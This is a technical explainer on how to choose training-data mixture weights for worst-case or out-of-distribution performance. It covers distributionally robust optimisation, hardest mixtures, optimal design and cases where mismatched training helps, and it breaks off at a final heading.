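# Optimising training data mixtures for worst-case or out-of-distribution performance

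## What is a training mixture, and what should it be chosen for?

A training mixture specifies how much of a machine-learning dataset comes from each source. A language model developer might take 70% of the text from web pages, 20% from computer code and 10% from encyclopaedias and books. The proportions matter because a model tends to do best on the kinds of data it has seen most, but its users may need it for other kinds too. Researchers in statistics, optimisation and machine learning have studied how to choose the proportions so that a model does well on average across several settings, or at least does not fail badly in any.

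Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give a small example of the problem. Their dataset has two classes and two populations, a majority and a minority, and the boundary between the classes lies in a different place for each population. Their model is a linear support vector machine, which can draw only one straight boundary for both populations. When they minimise the average loss over the whole dataset, the model classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. When they instead minimise the larger of the two populations' losses, it classifies 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority correctly.

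Słowik and Bottou report that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%. This average gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. Compared with the first classifier, the second is 14 points less accurate on the majority and 24 points more accurate on the minority, so it makes more mistakes in total when the majority is more than about 63% of the data. Which classifier is better depends on what it is for.

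### The basic terms

A *loss* is a number for how wrong a model is on one example. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The *risk* of a model on a distribution P is its expected loss on an example drawn at random from P. With θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss,

R(θ, P) = E_{x∼P} [ ℓ(θ, x) ].

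Nobody has the whole distribution, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the available examples, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the standard justification that, for any fixed model, the average loss over independent examples from P is an unbiased estimate of the risk on P. This justification does not directly extend to *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, which comes from a test distribution that differs from the training distribution.

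A *domain*, or group, is one source or subpopulation of data, treated as a distribution of its own: Wikipedia, Portuguese text, photographs taken at night. Given k domains P_1, …, P_k, the *mixture weights* w_1, …, w_k are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the training distribution is

P_w = Σ_i w_i P_i.

Sampling from P_w means picking domain i with probability w_i and then picking an example from that domain. How finely to divide the data into domains is a choice. In *Olmix* (2026), a framework for mixing data during language-model development, a domain can be a whole source or a single topic within a source, and a run of R tokens takes w_i·R of them from domain i. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a domain with a weight of 0.2 supplies 20 billion. If that domain holds only 5 billion tokens, the model trains on each of them four times.

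Many developers set the weights by rules of thumb that don't take the trained model's performance into account. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes two common baselines. Proportional sampling weights each domain by its size, which is the same as pooling all the data, and keeps repetition of any one domain to a minimum. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each domain's original share to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two languages make up 90% and 10% of a corpus, the temperature of 1.43 used for the multilingual model mBERT would change the shares to about 82% and 18%, and the 3.33 used for a later model, XLM-R, would change them to about 66% and 34%.

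Mixing also differs from filtering, in which a developer keeps only a subset of the examples. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *MixMin* and note that practitioners typically filter each source first and then mix what is left.

### Three things to aim for

The *test family* is the set of distributions Q_1, …, Q_m on which the model is meant to do well. These may be the training domains, as in the two-population example, or other distributions. *GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025), a method for choosing pretraining data, uses separate lists for training and testing, each with its own weights. In one set-up, the training list has seven text sources and the test list has six reasoning benchmarks. In another, the training list has mainstream languages and the test list has eight languages with little text available.

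One aim is the lowest average risk over the family:

min_θ Σ_j q_j R(θ, Q_j),

where the numbers q_j sum to 1 and express how much each test distribution matters. *Olmix* has an aim of this kind, with every downstream task counting equally. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, allow the family to be infinite and put a probability law over it. They also point out that the average risk over the family equals the risk on one test distribution, the mixture of all the members in their given proportions. Someone who knows the q_j in advance is therefore dealing with a single test distribution, even if it has many parts.

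A more cautious aim is the lowest worst-case risk:

min_θ max_j R(θ, Q_j).

This aim does not require specifying how often each test distribution will come up. Training with it is called *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), or *group DRO* when the family is a finite list of domains. A low worst-case risk also guarantees a low risk on every mixture of the distributions in the family. The set of all such mixtures is the family's *convex hull*, written Conv(P) in *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024). A model's risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the members, so it cannot exceed the risk on the worst of them. A classifier that does tolerably on both of Słowik and Bottou's populations therefore does tolerably on any blend of the two, including unseen ones. The argument does not cover a third population whose data is not a blend of the first two.

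The remaining aim is the lowest worst-case *excess loss*:

min_θ max_j [ R(θ, Q_j) − r_j ],

where r_j is a reference loss for test distribution j. Słowik and Bottou suggest the lowest risk that the same kind of model can reach when it has only Q_j to worry about, r_j = min_θ R(θ, Q_j). Others take the loss of a particular reference model. If a specialist reaches a loss of 2.0 on legal text and the shared model reaches 2.3, the excess loss there is 0.3.

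### Choosing a model and choosing data

All three formulas have min_θ in front of them: they describe the search for a model. Choosing a mixture is a search for data, and it has one more layer. For each candidate w, ordinary training produces a model

θ(w) = argmin_θ R(θ, P_w),

and the designer then looks for the w whose model scores best on the chosen aim. For the worst case this is

min_w max_j R(θ(w), Q_j).

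This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it. Chen and colleagues describe the same structure for language models, with the loss on held-out data as the outer score. They note that solving it directly is often impractical because each candidate mixture needs its own training run.

People often confuse DRO with mixture design, and the two-population example shows the difference. DRO searches over boundary lines and scores each by its performance on whichever population it classifies worse. Mixture design searches over the minority's share of the training set. The designer trains an ordinary classifier at 10% minority data, another at 20%, and so on, then compares the classifiers on both populations. If every training run finds an exact minimum and data is unlimited, the designer's best result can match the DRO solution but not beat it, because DRO can choose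 any line, while the designer can choose only from lines that some mixture produces. Under suitable conditions a single mixture produces the DRO solution, which is one reason people confuse the two problems. Another is that the usual DRO algorithms keep a running set of weights on the domains, and these weights look like a mixture.

Guerra and colleagues say that DRO deals with robustness during training and doesn't change the training distribution itself. Their own work shows how freely that distribution can sometimes be chosen. One of their applications is electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs an object's inner conductivity from voltages and currents at its surface. The experimenters decide which voltage patterns to apply, so they can design a new training distribution, whereas a language-model developer has to blend existing sources.

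What to optimise for and what to search over are separate decisions, and researchers have combined them in most of the possible ways. *MixMin* designs a mixture for a single target distribution, and Thudi and colleagues distinguish it from mixing for DRO because the objective is different. Fan and colleagues also design a mixture, but with a worst-case aim, by moving the domain weights towards whatever helps the target task that is currently improving most slowly. DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and colleagues for language-model pretraining, uses DRO to design a mixture. It runs DRO on a small *proxy model*, with excess loss over a reference model as the objective. As *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) explains, it then averages the domain weights over that run to get the final mixture. A larger model trains on this mixture in the ordinary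 way, and the proxy, the only model trained with DRO, is not used again.

### Two ways to apply the weights

A developer who has settled on weights can put them into effect by *resampling*, which means drawing examples from domain i with probability w_i. The alternative is *reweighting*: draw equally from every domain and multiply each example's loss by its domain's weight. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, a method for finding mixtures by gradient descent, give the short proof that the two aim at the same model. If one first draws the domain and then the example, the expected loss is

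E_{i∼w} E_{x∼P_i} [ ℓ(θ, x) ] = Σ_i w_i R(θ, P_i),

and the right-hand side is exactly a sum of domain losses with the weights as multipliers. (Drawing equally from k domains brings in an extra factor of 1/k. It changes the size of the training steps, but not the location of the minimum.) Tan and colleagues need this result because a sampling proportion is awkward to differentiate, while a multiplier on a loss is easy, so they can adjust the weights with the same gradient machinery that trains the model.

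Resampling and reweighting give the same gradient only in expectation. Suppose two domains have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and examples from both give gradients of the same size. Resampling counts every example once, while reweighting, with the factor of 1/k corrected, counts half the examples 1.8 times and the other half 0.2 times. This makes the average squared gradient 1.64 times as large for the same expected direction, so the training signal is noisier, and half the computation goes into examples that contribute little. Resampling also has a drawback when a domain is small, because a high weight then means repeating the same few examples many times.

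Engineering constraints can instead favour reweighting the loss over changing the sampling proportions. *DomainPilot* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning mixtures, argues that changing the proportions from batch to batch disrupts data pipelines built to read from disk in sequence and leaves processors idle while they wait. Reweighting avoids this because it changes only the loss calculation. The problem arises mainly in *dynamic* mixing, where the weights change during training. In *static* mixing, a team fixes the weights beforehand and can write the data to disk in the right proportions.

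### Where the ideas come from

The worst-case aim is older than machine learning. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, made it a principle of statistics to choose the decision rule whose largest risk, over all possible states of the world, is smallest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace how operations research arrived at a similar aim separately. Stochastic programming, from the 1950s, minimises expected loss under a distribution that the planner is assumed to know. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, drops the distribution and guards against the worst value in a set, which can make its decisions too cautious to be useful. DRO sits between them and guards against the worst *distribution* in a set. Kuhn and colleagues credit its beginnings to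 Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Much of the later work guards against every distribution within some distance of the observed data, which is a far larger set than a short list of domains.

The practice of weighting data comes from work on *covariate shift*, which Shimodaira described in 2000. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between training and testing, but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying the loss on each training input x by p_test(x)/p_train(x), the ratio of its density in the test data to its density in the training data. The training density cancels in the expectation, leaving the risk on the test distribution. If night photographs make up 10% of the training set and 40% of the test set, each night photograph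 gets a weight of 4 and each daytime photograph a weight of 2/3. The method requires some night photographs in the training set. Kimura and Hino report that it can also be unstable in practice, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) repeats a related warning from earlier work that the weights can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance.

Mixture weights are a coarser form of the same reweighting, with one ratio per domain instead of one per input. If domain i makes up a share s_i of the pooled data, giving it weight w_i amounts to multiplying its losses by w_i/s_i. Because each domain has its own labels, weighting by domain allows the labelling rule to differ between domains. The rule does differ in Słowik and Bottou's example, where ratios that depend only on the input would be identical for a majority point and a minority point in the same position.

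## Why not train on the test distribution?

Importance weighting treats any difference between training and test data as a fault to correct, and much of the theory of distribution shift takes the same view. Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, show that the expected gap between a model's test risk and its training loss is at most

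√(2σ²γ + 2σ²r/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, σ measures how widely the loss varies, r bounds how strongly the trained model depends on the particular examples drawn, and γ bounds the divergence between the training and test distributions. More data shrinks only the second term. The result is only an upper limit that must hold for the most harmful mismatch of a given size, and some mismatches improve test performance.

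### When the weights matter

The choice of mixture sometimes makes no difference. Suppose the loss is squared error, data is unlimited, and the model can represent a function f that gives the average label for each input in every domain. Then every mixture that covers all the inputs leads to the same model, because f has the lowest possible loss at each input and therefore under any weighting of the inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a similar limit for kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. With enough data, the prediction approaches the true function if the kernel can express it.

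The weights start to matter when any of these conditions fails. For example, labels conflict when two domains contain the same inputs but the label is always 0 in the first domain and always 1 in the second. If the second domain has weight w, a model trained with squared error predicts w everywhere. Its error is w² on the first domain and (1 − w)² on the second, so the worst-case error is lowest at w = 1/2. Neither more data nor a larger model helps unless the input reveals the domain.

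A model that is too simple must make errors somewhere, and the weighting of the training data determines where. This was part of the problem with using a single straight boundary for two populations. When data is limited, the weighting also determines which predictions are precise and which are noisy.

### Fitting a line

The last two effects can oppose each other, even in a very small problem. Suppose the true relationship is a straight line, y = a + bx, and each label has independent noise with variance s². Test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. A designer can collect up to n labels and choose the training inputs, as long as they are balanced around zero.

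Least squares estimates the line's height at zero with variance s²/n and its slope with variance s²/(nV), where V is the variance of the training inputs. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction at x is

(s²/n)(1 + x²/V).

A larger V lowers the prediction variance at every x except zero, where it has no effect. Uniform training inputs give V = 1/3. In units of s²/n, the prediction variance then averages 2 over the test inputs and reaches 4 at the ends. Putting half the training inputs at −1 and half at 1 raises V to 1, which lowers the average to 4/3 and the maximum to 2. Uniform training would need 50% more labels to match that average and twice as many to match that maximum.

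The bound from Masiha and colleagues gives no guarantee for training on the two endpoints. The uniform distribution assigns them zero probability, so the divergence γ is infinite.

Now suppose the true function is y = x², without noise, and the designer still fits a line. By symmetry the fitted line is flat, and its height is V, the average of x² over the training inputs. Uniform training puts the line at 1/3, with a mean squared error of 4/45 on the test inputs. With endpoint training, every label is 1, so the line is at 1 and the test error is 8/15, six times as large. The designer can't detect this error from the training loss, which is zero.

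| Training inputs | Mean variance, in s²/n | Worst variance, in s²/n | Mean squared error if truth is x² | Worst squared error if truth is x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 4 | 4/45 ≈ 0.09 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| Endpoints only | 4/3 | 2 | 8/15 ≈ 0.53 | 1 |
| 75% uniform, 25% endpoints | 5/3 | 3 | 7/60 ≈ 0.12 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The blend in the last row puts the line at 1/2, and no other line has a smaller worst-case error on x². So even with a misspecified model, the best training distribution depends on the aim and isn't always the test distribution. For average error with unlimited data, matched training is hard to beat, because it minimises the same quantity the test measures. The advantage of endpoint training depends on the assumption that the truth is a line.

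With both noise and curvature, the better choice depends on the amount of data. Endpoint training reduces variance by (2/3)s²/n but adds 4/9 in misspecification error, so its average error is lower only when n is below 1.5s², or 150 labels if the noise variance is 100. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, González (2015) finds the same split for linear models in general, with a noise term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and a misspecification term that remains as n grows.

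A designer may not know the test distribution at all. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) consider this case in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, looking at the worst error over all sufficiently diverse test distributions within a known range of inputs. They find that training on inputs drawn uniformly from that range is optimal. Their diversity condition excludes test distributions concentrated on a few inputs.

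### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians have long studied where to take measurements, under the name *optimal experimental design*. The standard setting is a model that is linear in p features of the input, with prediction θᵀf(x). For the line, f(x) = (1, x) and p = 2. A design ξ is a distribution over training inputs, and its information matrix is

M(ξ) = E_{x∼ξ} [ f(x) f(x)ᵀ ].

The variance of the prediction at x is then (s²/n)·d(x, ξ), where d(x, ξ) = f(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ f(x). Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for continuous features on a closed and bounded range of inputs, three statements about a design are equivalent:

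- ξ maximises the determinant of M(ξ), which makes the joint uncertainty about the coefficients as small as possible.
- ξ minimises the largest value of d(x, ξ) over the range.
- The largest value of d(x, ξ) equals p.

The average of d(x, ξ) over the design's own inputs is the trace of M(ξ)⁻¹M(ξ), which is always p. The largest value therefore can't be below p, which proves part of the theorem. With two parameters, training at the endpoints attains this lower bound of 2, so no other placement of the n labels has a lower worst-case variance.

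By the same algebra, the average variance under matched training, where training and test inputs share a distribution, is p·s²/n, whatever that distribution is. (This is where the 2 for uniform training came from.) The optimal design's variance at its worst input is therefore no higher than the average variance under matched training.

All of this assumes that the model has the right features. If the designer suspects a curve and fits a quadratic, the optimal design puts a third of the labels at each of −1, 0 and 1, and it recovers x² exactly. But x³ equals x at all three points, so if the true function were x³, the fit would be a perfect straight line. A design with only as many distinct inputs as parameters leaves no extra inputs for checking the model.

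### Unrelated domains

Mismatch can also help when the domains have nothing to do with one another. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, illustrate this with a history exam that is 90% European and 10% Chinese. A student has 100 hours to prepare, and studying one topic does nothing for the other. If the error on a topic is 1/h after h hours, splitting the time 90/10 gives an average error of

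0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2%.

A 75/25 split gives the minimum error, 1.6%. The first hours on a topic help most, and under the 90/10 plan, study of Chinese history stops while the gains are still large. If every domain's error instead falls as 1/n^α, the best share for a domain with test share p is proportional to p^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1/2, the best split is about 81/19 and the benefit is much smaller, with the error falling from 12.65% to 12.29%.

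If the error on each topic is 1/h, an equal split has the same 2% average error as the 90/10 plan, but its error is 2% on both topics, while the 90/10 plan has a 10% error on Chinese history. This is the Kiefer-Wolfowitz result again, with one parameter per domain.

For these power laws, Medvedev and Lyu's team find that the best mixture lowers the error by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate at which it falls as data grows. The rate can change when data from one distribution also informs predictions on another. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) works out such a case for ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares. If the shifted distribution puts more weight on what the paper calls high-frequency directions, n shifted samples are more informative about the target than n target samples, and the error falls as a higher power of n. With the opposite shift,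 the rate changes only when there are polynomially more shifted samples than target samples.

### Dual distributions

González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, argue that mismatched training can outperform matched training whatever the target function is. González's thesis describes simulations that paired 31 distributions on the interval from −1 to 1, one for training and one for testing, with 1,000 random classification rules and 100 datasets per rule. Mismatched training beat matched training in most runs for 14% of the pairs. In a regression version with a deliberately simple model, the figure was 30% with 100 training points, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000. A different training distribution chosen blindly is therefore unlikely to help, but the benefit doesn't disappear with a larger sample.

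González calls the best training distribution for a given test distribution its *dual*. It minimises the expected test error, averaged over training sets, noise and target functions, so finding it doesn't require knowing the target function. With 100 training points and a three-feature model built from sines and cosines, training on the dual cut the error by 46% for exponentially distributed test inputs and by 21% for a narrow Gaussian. The gain was only 0.5% for uniform test inputs because, by the equivalence theorem, uniform training with these features already gives the same variance, p·s²/n, at every input.

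The gains on real data were smaller. González could not draw new inputs for 17 benchmark datasets, so he reweighted the examples he had. Error fell on all six classification datasets, most on one of the breast-cancer sets, where it went from 27.5% to 25.7%. Eight of the 11 regression datasets improved slightly, and the other three did not improve. The smaller gains are partly due to the noise that reweighting adds, because n examples with unequal weights w_i are equivalent to only about (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i² equally weighted ones. With the earlier weights of 1.8 and 0.2, 100 examples count as 61.

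Canatar and colleagues replace simulation with a formula for the average test error of kernel regression. They break the kernel into component functions φ_1, φ_2, … that are uncorrelated and of equal size under the training distribution, and then compute how these overlap under the test distribution:

O_ij = E_{x∼test} [ φ_i(x) φ_j(x) ].

If the training and test distributions match, O is the identity matrix. If they differ and the labels are noise-free, the test error is vᵀO′v plus the error the model would have if tested on its training distribution. Here O′ is O minus a multiple of the identity, and v depends on the task, the kernel, the training distribution and the sample size. O′ can have negative eigenvalues, so a mismatch can lower the error. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the formula agrees closely with the paper's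 experiments.

Because the formula is differentiable, they can optimise the training distribution by gradient descent. They tried this on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, with a uniform test distribution over the images. They gave each image its own sampling probability. At each step, they compute the predicted error for a sample of 30 images and adjust the probabilities to lower it, without training a model.

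The optimised distribution gave lower error than uniform sampling at 30 images, and neural networks with 2,000 units per layer behaved as the formula predicted. It favoured typical images, near the centre of their class, whereas the extremes were best in the line example, so oversampling unusual cases is not a general rule. The best distribution also became flatter as the sample grew, and one tuned for a small sample could do worse than uniform sampling at a larger size. The search needs the exact test distribution and the label of every image in the pool, so it is more useful for studying good training distributions than for reducing the number of labels needed.

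Canatar and colleagues found a similar crossover in linear regression. Their target depended on 60 input directions, but strongly on only 40. Training data that varied only along the 40 strong directions gave the lower error when there were fewer than 60 examples, but with more examples it left an error that adding data could not remove.

### When computation is the limit

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, asks whether mismatch would still help if each training distribution came with the best learner for it. Earlier results on beneficial mismatch fix the learning method, so the mismatch may only be making up for a poor learner. This objection does not apply to the line example, since with Gaussian noise no unbiased method beats least squares on either design, but the gain there is only a constant factor. Pérez-Guijarro asks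 whether mismatch can make the difference between being able to learn something efficiently and not being able to.

Pérez-Guijarro proves that if *one-way functions* exist, then for some *concept class* and test distribution, the class is learnable from a different training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Much of cryptography assumes they exist, but nobody has proved it. A concept class is a set of possible yes-or-no rules on strings of n bits. It counts as learnable here if an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy on the test distribution using time and a number of examples that grow only polynomially.

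The proof encodes what the learner needs in the frequencies of the training inputs. It starts from a rule that is easy to compute given a short advice string, one for each n, but that no efficient algorithm can learn from test-distribution examples. One-way functions guarantee that such rules exist, because they can be used to build functions that look random to any efficient observer. The training distribution then uses one input for each bit of advice, with probability p₀ if the bit is 0 and 2p₀ if it is 1. For example, advice of 10, followed by the fixed ending 01, becomes four inputs with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Without the ending, advice of all zeros and advice of all ones would give the same distribution. The learner counts how often each input appears, reads off the advice and computes the rule, without using the labels.

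Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this "may appear somewhat artificial", because there is no efficient way to draw samples from such a distribution. He therefore gives a second construction without this problem. Each rule in the class has a secret key of n bits, and he changes the rule's labels on n particular inputs to encode the key. Training only on those inputs is easy to arrange and soon reveals the key. Under the uniform test distribution, those inputs have total probability n/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10²⁸, so an efficient learner will practically never see one. This construction still relies on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and he leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The barrier is also purely computational, since a learner with unlimited time could learn the rule from polynomially many uniform examples.

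Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, look for training distributions that help without depending on the target. They describe encoding the target in the training distribution as a form of "cheating". Their main example is the *parity* function, where each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values in a hidden subset. When the inputs are uniform and some labels are wrong, polynomially many examples contain enough information to identify the subset, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find it. With uniform inputs, no single position is correlated with the label if the subset contains two or more positions.

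Their remedy is to draw half the training inputs from a distribution in which each value is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d. Positions inside the subset then correlate with the label more strongly than positions outside it. With 100 positions and a subset of 10, the correlations among these biased inputs, before label noise, are about 0.83 inside the subset and 0.80 outside it. An efficient algorithm can use this gap to identify the subset and then predict labels for inputs from any distribution, including the uniform one. The same training distribution works for every possible subset, so it contains no information about which one determines the label. In their experiments, standard gradient descent on a two-layer network also learned noisy parities this way. They leave open whether a suitable training distribution could allow efficient learning of every function that a neural network of moderate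 size can represent.

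## When does one fixed mixture minimise the worst-case error?

A fixed mixture is simpler to use than DRO because, once the weights are known, any ordinary training pipeline can use them. For the mixture to match DRO, the DRO model must minimise the average loss on some mixture, and training on that mixture must not return a different, worse model. Either condition can fail. In this section, the test family is the k training domains, and R_i(θ) means R(θ, P_i), the risk on domain i.

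### The hardest mixture

The largest of k numbers equals their largest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the largest number. The DRO problem is therefore the same as

min_θ max_w Σ_i w_i R_i(θ),

where w ranges over all mixture weights. Swapping the order gives

max_w min_θ Σ_i w_i R_i(θ).

The inner minimum is now the lowest risk that any model can reach on mixture w. Maximising over w finds the *hardest mixture*, the one where this lowest risk is greatest. The maximum can't exceed the DRO value, since a model with a risk of at most V on every domain also has a risk of at most V on every mixture. *Minimax theorems*, the first of which John von Neumann proved in 1928, give conditions under which the two values are equal.

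Suppose they are equal, with common value V. Let θ* be a DRO model and w* a hardest mixture. The risk of θ* is at most V on every domain, and therefore on w*. No model has a risk below V on w*, so θ* minimises the risk on that mixture. It also follows that θ* has a risk of exactly V on every domain with positive weight in w*.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives sufficient conditions. It is enough that the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and that the set of models and the set of test distributions are both convex and compact. If a developer could pick a model at random for each test example, the two values would be equal even for a non-convex loss. Convexity makes this random choice unnecessary, because with a convex loss the average of the candidate models does at least as well as a random choice among them, and a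 convex set of models contains that average. Continuity and compactness ensure that a best model exists. (The function e^(−θ), for example, keeps falling as θ grows and never reaches a minimum.) The set of mixtures of finitely many domains is always convex and compact.

### When training misses the DRO model

The hardest mixture may have other minimisers besides the DRO model. Take the earlier pair of domains with conflicting labels, always 0 in the first and always 1 in the second, and let θ be the model's single prediction. Squared error with equal weights gave the DRO solution, θ = 1/2. Absolute error is convex too, but with equal weights its average is

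½θ + ½(1 − θ) = ½

for every θ between 0 and 1. Training might return 1/2, with a worst-case error of 1/2, or it might return 0, with a worst-case error of 1. Any other weights make either 0 or 1 the only minimiser, so no mixture reliably produces the DRO model.

A small penalty of 0.01·θ² makes the minimiser unique but extremely sensitive to the weights. The minimiser is θ = 0 when the second domain has weight 0.5, θ = 1/2 at 0.505, and θ = 1 at 0.51.

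*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a similar example for classification error. A player must guess 0 or 1 without knowing how likely each is. The hardest distribution is a fair coin, against which every strategy is wrong half the time. Always guessing 1 therefore does as well as any other strategy against the fair coin, but it is wrong every time if the outcome is always 0. Only guessing 0 or 1 at random with equal chances limits the expected error to one half whatever the distribution, so finding the hardest distribution is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the robust strategy.

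Training on the hardest mixture is sufficient if the loss satisfies a condition called *relative strictness*, the minimax and maximin values are equal, and training reaches a minimum. Relative strictness requires that all models that minimise expected loss on a given distribution have the same expected loss as each other on every distribution in the family. The parameters need not be unique, since two neural networks with different parameters but identical predictions have the same expected losses.

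### Non-convex losses

Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the argument above doesn't apply directly. Sagawa and Hashimoto's team give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. The DRO model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives one of two other models, whatever the weights, and each has a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, work out how much of the correspondence still holds. Their theorem 1 shows that, for a finite list of domains with differentiable risks, any local minimum θ* of the DRO problem is a *stationary point* of some mixture's risk, meaning that the gradient of that risk is zero at θ*. To prove this, they suppose that no weighted average of the k domain risks' gradients at θ* is zero. Some direction then lowers all k risks at once.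 A small step in that direction would lower the worst-case risk, so θ* couldn't have been a local minimum.

Theorem 2 extends this to infinite families. One extra condition is *tightness*, which means that for any small ε, a single bounded region must contain at least 1 − ε of the probability of every distribution in the family. The set of all bell curves of width 1, centred anywhere on the number line, is not tight, so mixtures of them can spread out for ever without approaching any distribution. Images have bounded pixel values, so families of slightly altered images meet the condition. If the theorem's smoothness conditions also hold, a classifier that is robust to such alterations is a stationary point for some distribution of images. That distribution depends on which alterations the family allows.

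Theorem 3 goes in the other direction. If θ* is a local minimum of a mixture's risk, then it is also a local minimum of the DRO problem

min_θ max_i [ R_i(θ) − r_i ], with r_i = R_i(θ*).

At θ* all the differences are zero. Lowering the largest difference would require lowering every domain's risk, which would also lower the mixture's risk. The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because the constants come from the trained model and may not describe a sensible aim. Even the classifier that got only 58% of the minority right in Słowik and Bottou's two-population example solves a DRO problem of this kind.

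Theorem 1 promises only a stationary point, while theorem 3 requires a local minimum. For convex losses the two are the same. To show that they can differ in general, Słowik and Bottou use two domains with risks

R_1(θ) = tanh(1 + θ) + εθ²,
R_2(θ) = tanh(1 − θ) + εθ²,

where ε is small and positive. R_1 rises through θ = 0 while R_2 falls, so the larger of the two is lowest at θ = 0, where both are about 0.76. The slopes there are equal and opposite, so only equal weights give zero gradient. But both curves bend downwards at that point, and so does their average. The DRO solution is therefore a local *maximum* of the mixture's risk, and gradient descent will move away from it.

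With ε = 0.01, training on equal weights ends near θ = 2.75 or −2.75. The average risk falls from 0.76 to 0.10, but the worst-case risk rises to 1.07. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because no weights make the model settle between the two minima. In their earlier paper, Słowik and Bottou show that as the weight on the second domain grows, the minimum that favours the first domain eventually disappears and the model jumps to the other minimum.

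This can't happen if every domain's risk curves upwards at the DRO solution, because every mixture's risk then curves upwards too. Słowik and Bottou think that large neural networks usually avoid the problem, since training tends to follow paths where the loss is nearly flat except in a few directions of positive curvature, but they say a definitive statement would need more evidence. Even where the DRO model is a local minimum of the right mixture, training on that mixture may end in a different minimum.

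### Searching over functions

The usual losses are convex in a network's predictions, though not in its parameters. Cross-entropy, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which is convex in that probability. MixMax (Thudi and Maddison, ICLR 2025) uses this convexity by treating the model as a function f instead of a list of parameters. Averaging the predictions of two functions gives another function, so the set of all functions is convex. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their predictions.

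Thudi and Maddison prove a minimax theorem for the set of all functions whose outputs stay within a fixed bound, given a finite list of domains and a loss that is continuous, bounded and convex in the prediction. At least one function that minimises the loss on a hardest mixture is then a DRO solution. The set of bounded functions isn't compact under the usual measures of distance, but the set of mixture weights is, and the theorem by Maurice Sion that they use needs only one of the two to be compact. Cross-entropy becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to a label that occurs, so they assume that every label has at least a small probability.

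With cross-entropy or squared error, each mixture also has only one best function, apart from its values on inputs with zero probability. Training that reaches the optimum on a hardest mixture therefore gives the DRO function.

With cross-entropy, the best function for P_w predicts the true label probabilities P_w(y|x), and its risk is the expected *conditional entropy*

H_w(Y|X) = E_{x∼P_w} [ −Σ_y P_w(y|x) log P_w(y|x) ].

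The hardest mixture is thus the one whose labels are least predictable from the inputs. For squared error, the average conditional variance replaces the entropy. Both are concave in w, so any local maximum over the weights is also global. As Grünwald and Dawid note, the lowest achievable risk is concave for any loss, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in the distribution. Cross-entropy and squared error also have a formula for the best function, which removes the need to train a model on every candidate mixture.

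Grünwald and Dawid trace the link between robustness and entropy to Topsøe's 1979 work on logarithmic loss, and they extend the idea of entropy to other losses. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) applies the link to predicting a label Y from inputs. One of its results covers all distributions that share the observed inputs, the observed average of Y² and the observed average of Y times each input. Over that family, no function, linear or not, has a lower worst-case squared error than the least-squares line. The families of distributions the paper considers can be so large that finding the one with the highest entropy is hard in general, whereas MixMax searches over only k weights.

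The theory assumes that the model can represent the best function. A straight line cannot represent x², for example. Suppose the inputs are always 0 in domain A and are −1 or 1 with equal probability in domain B. The label x² is perfectly predictable under every mixture, so the conditional variance is always zero and gives MixMax no basis for choosing a mixture. But the line's worst-case squared error is 0.25 with equal weights and 0.81 with a 90/10 split. Thudi and Maddison note that their minimax theorem also holds for smaller closed, convex sets of functions, which would include straight lines. However, the formula for the best function no longer applies.

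### Two biased coins

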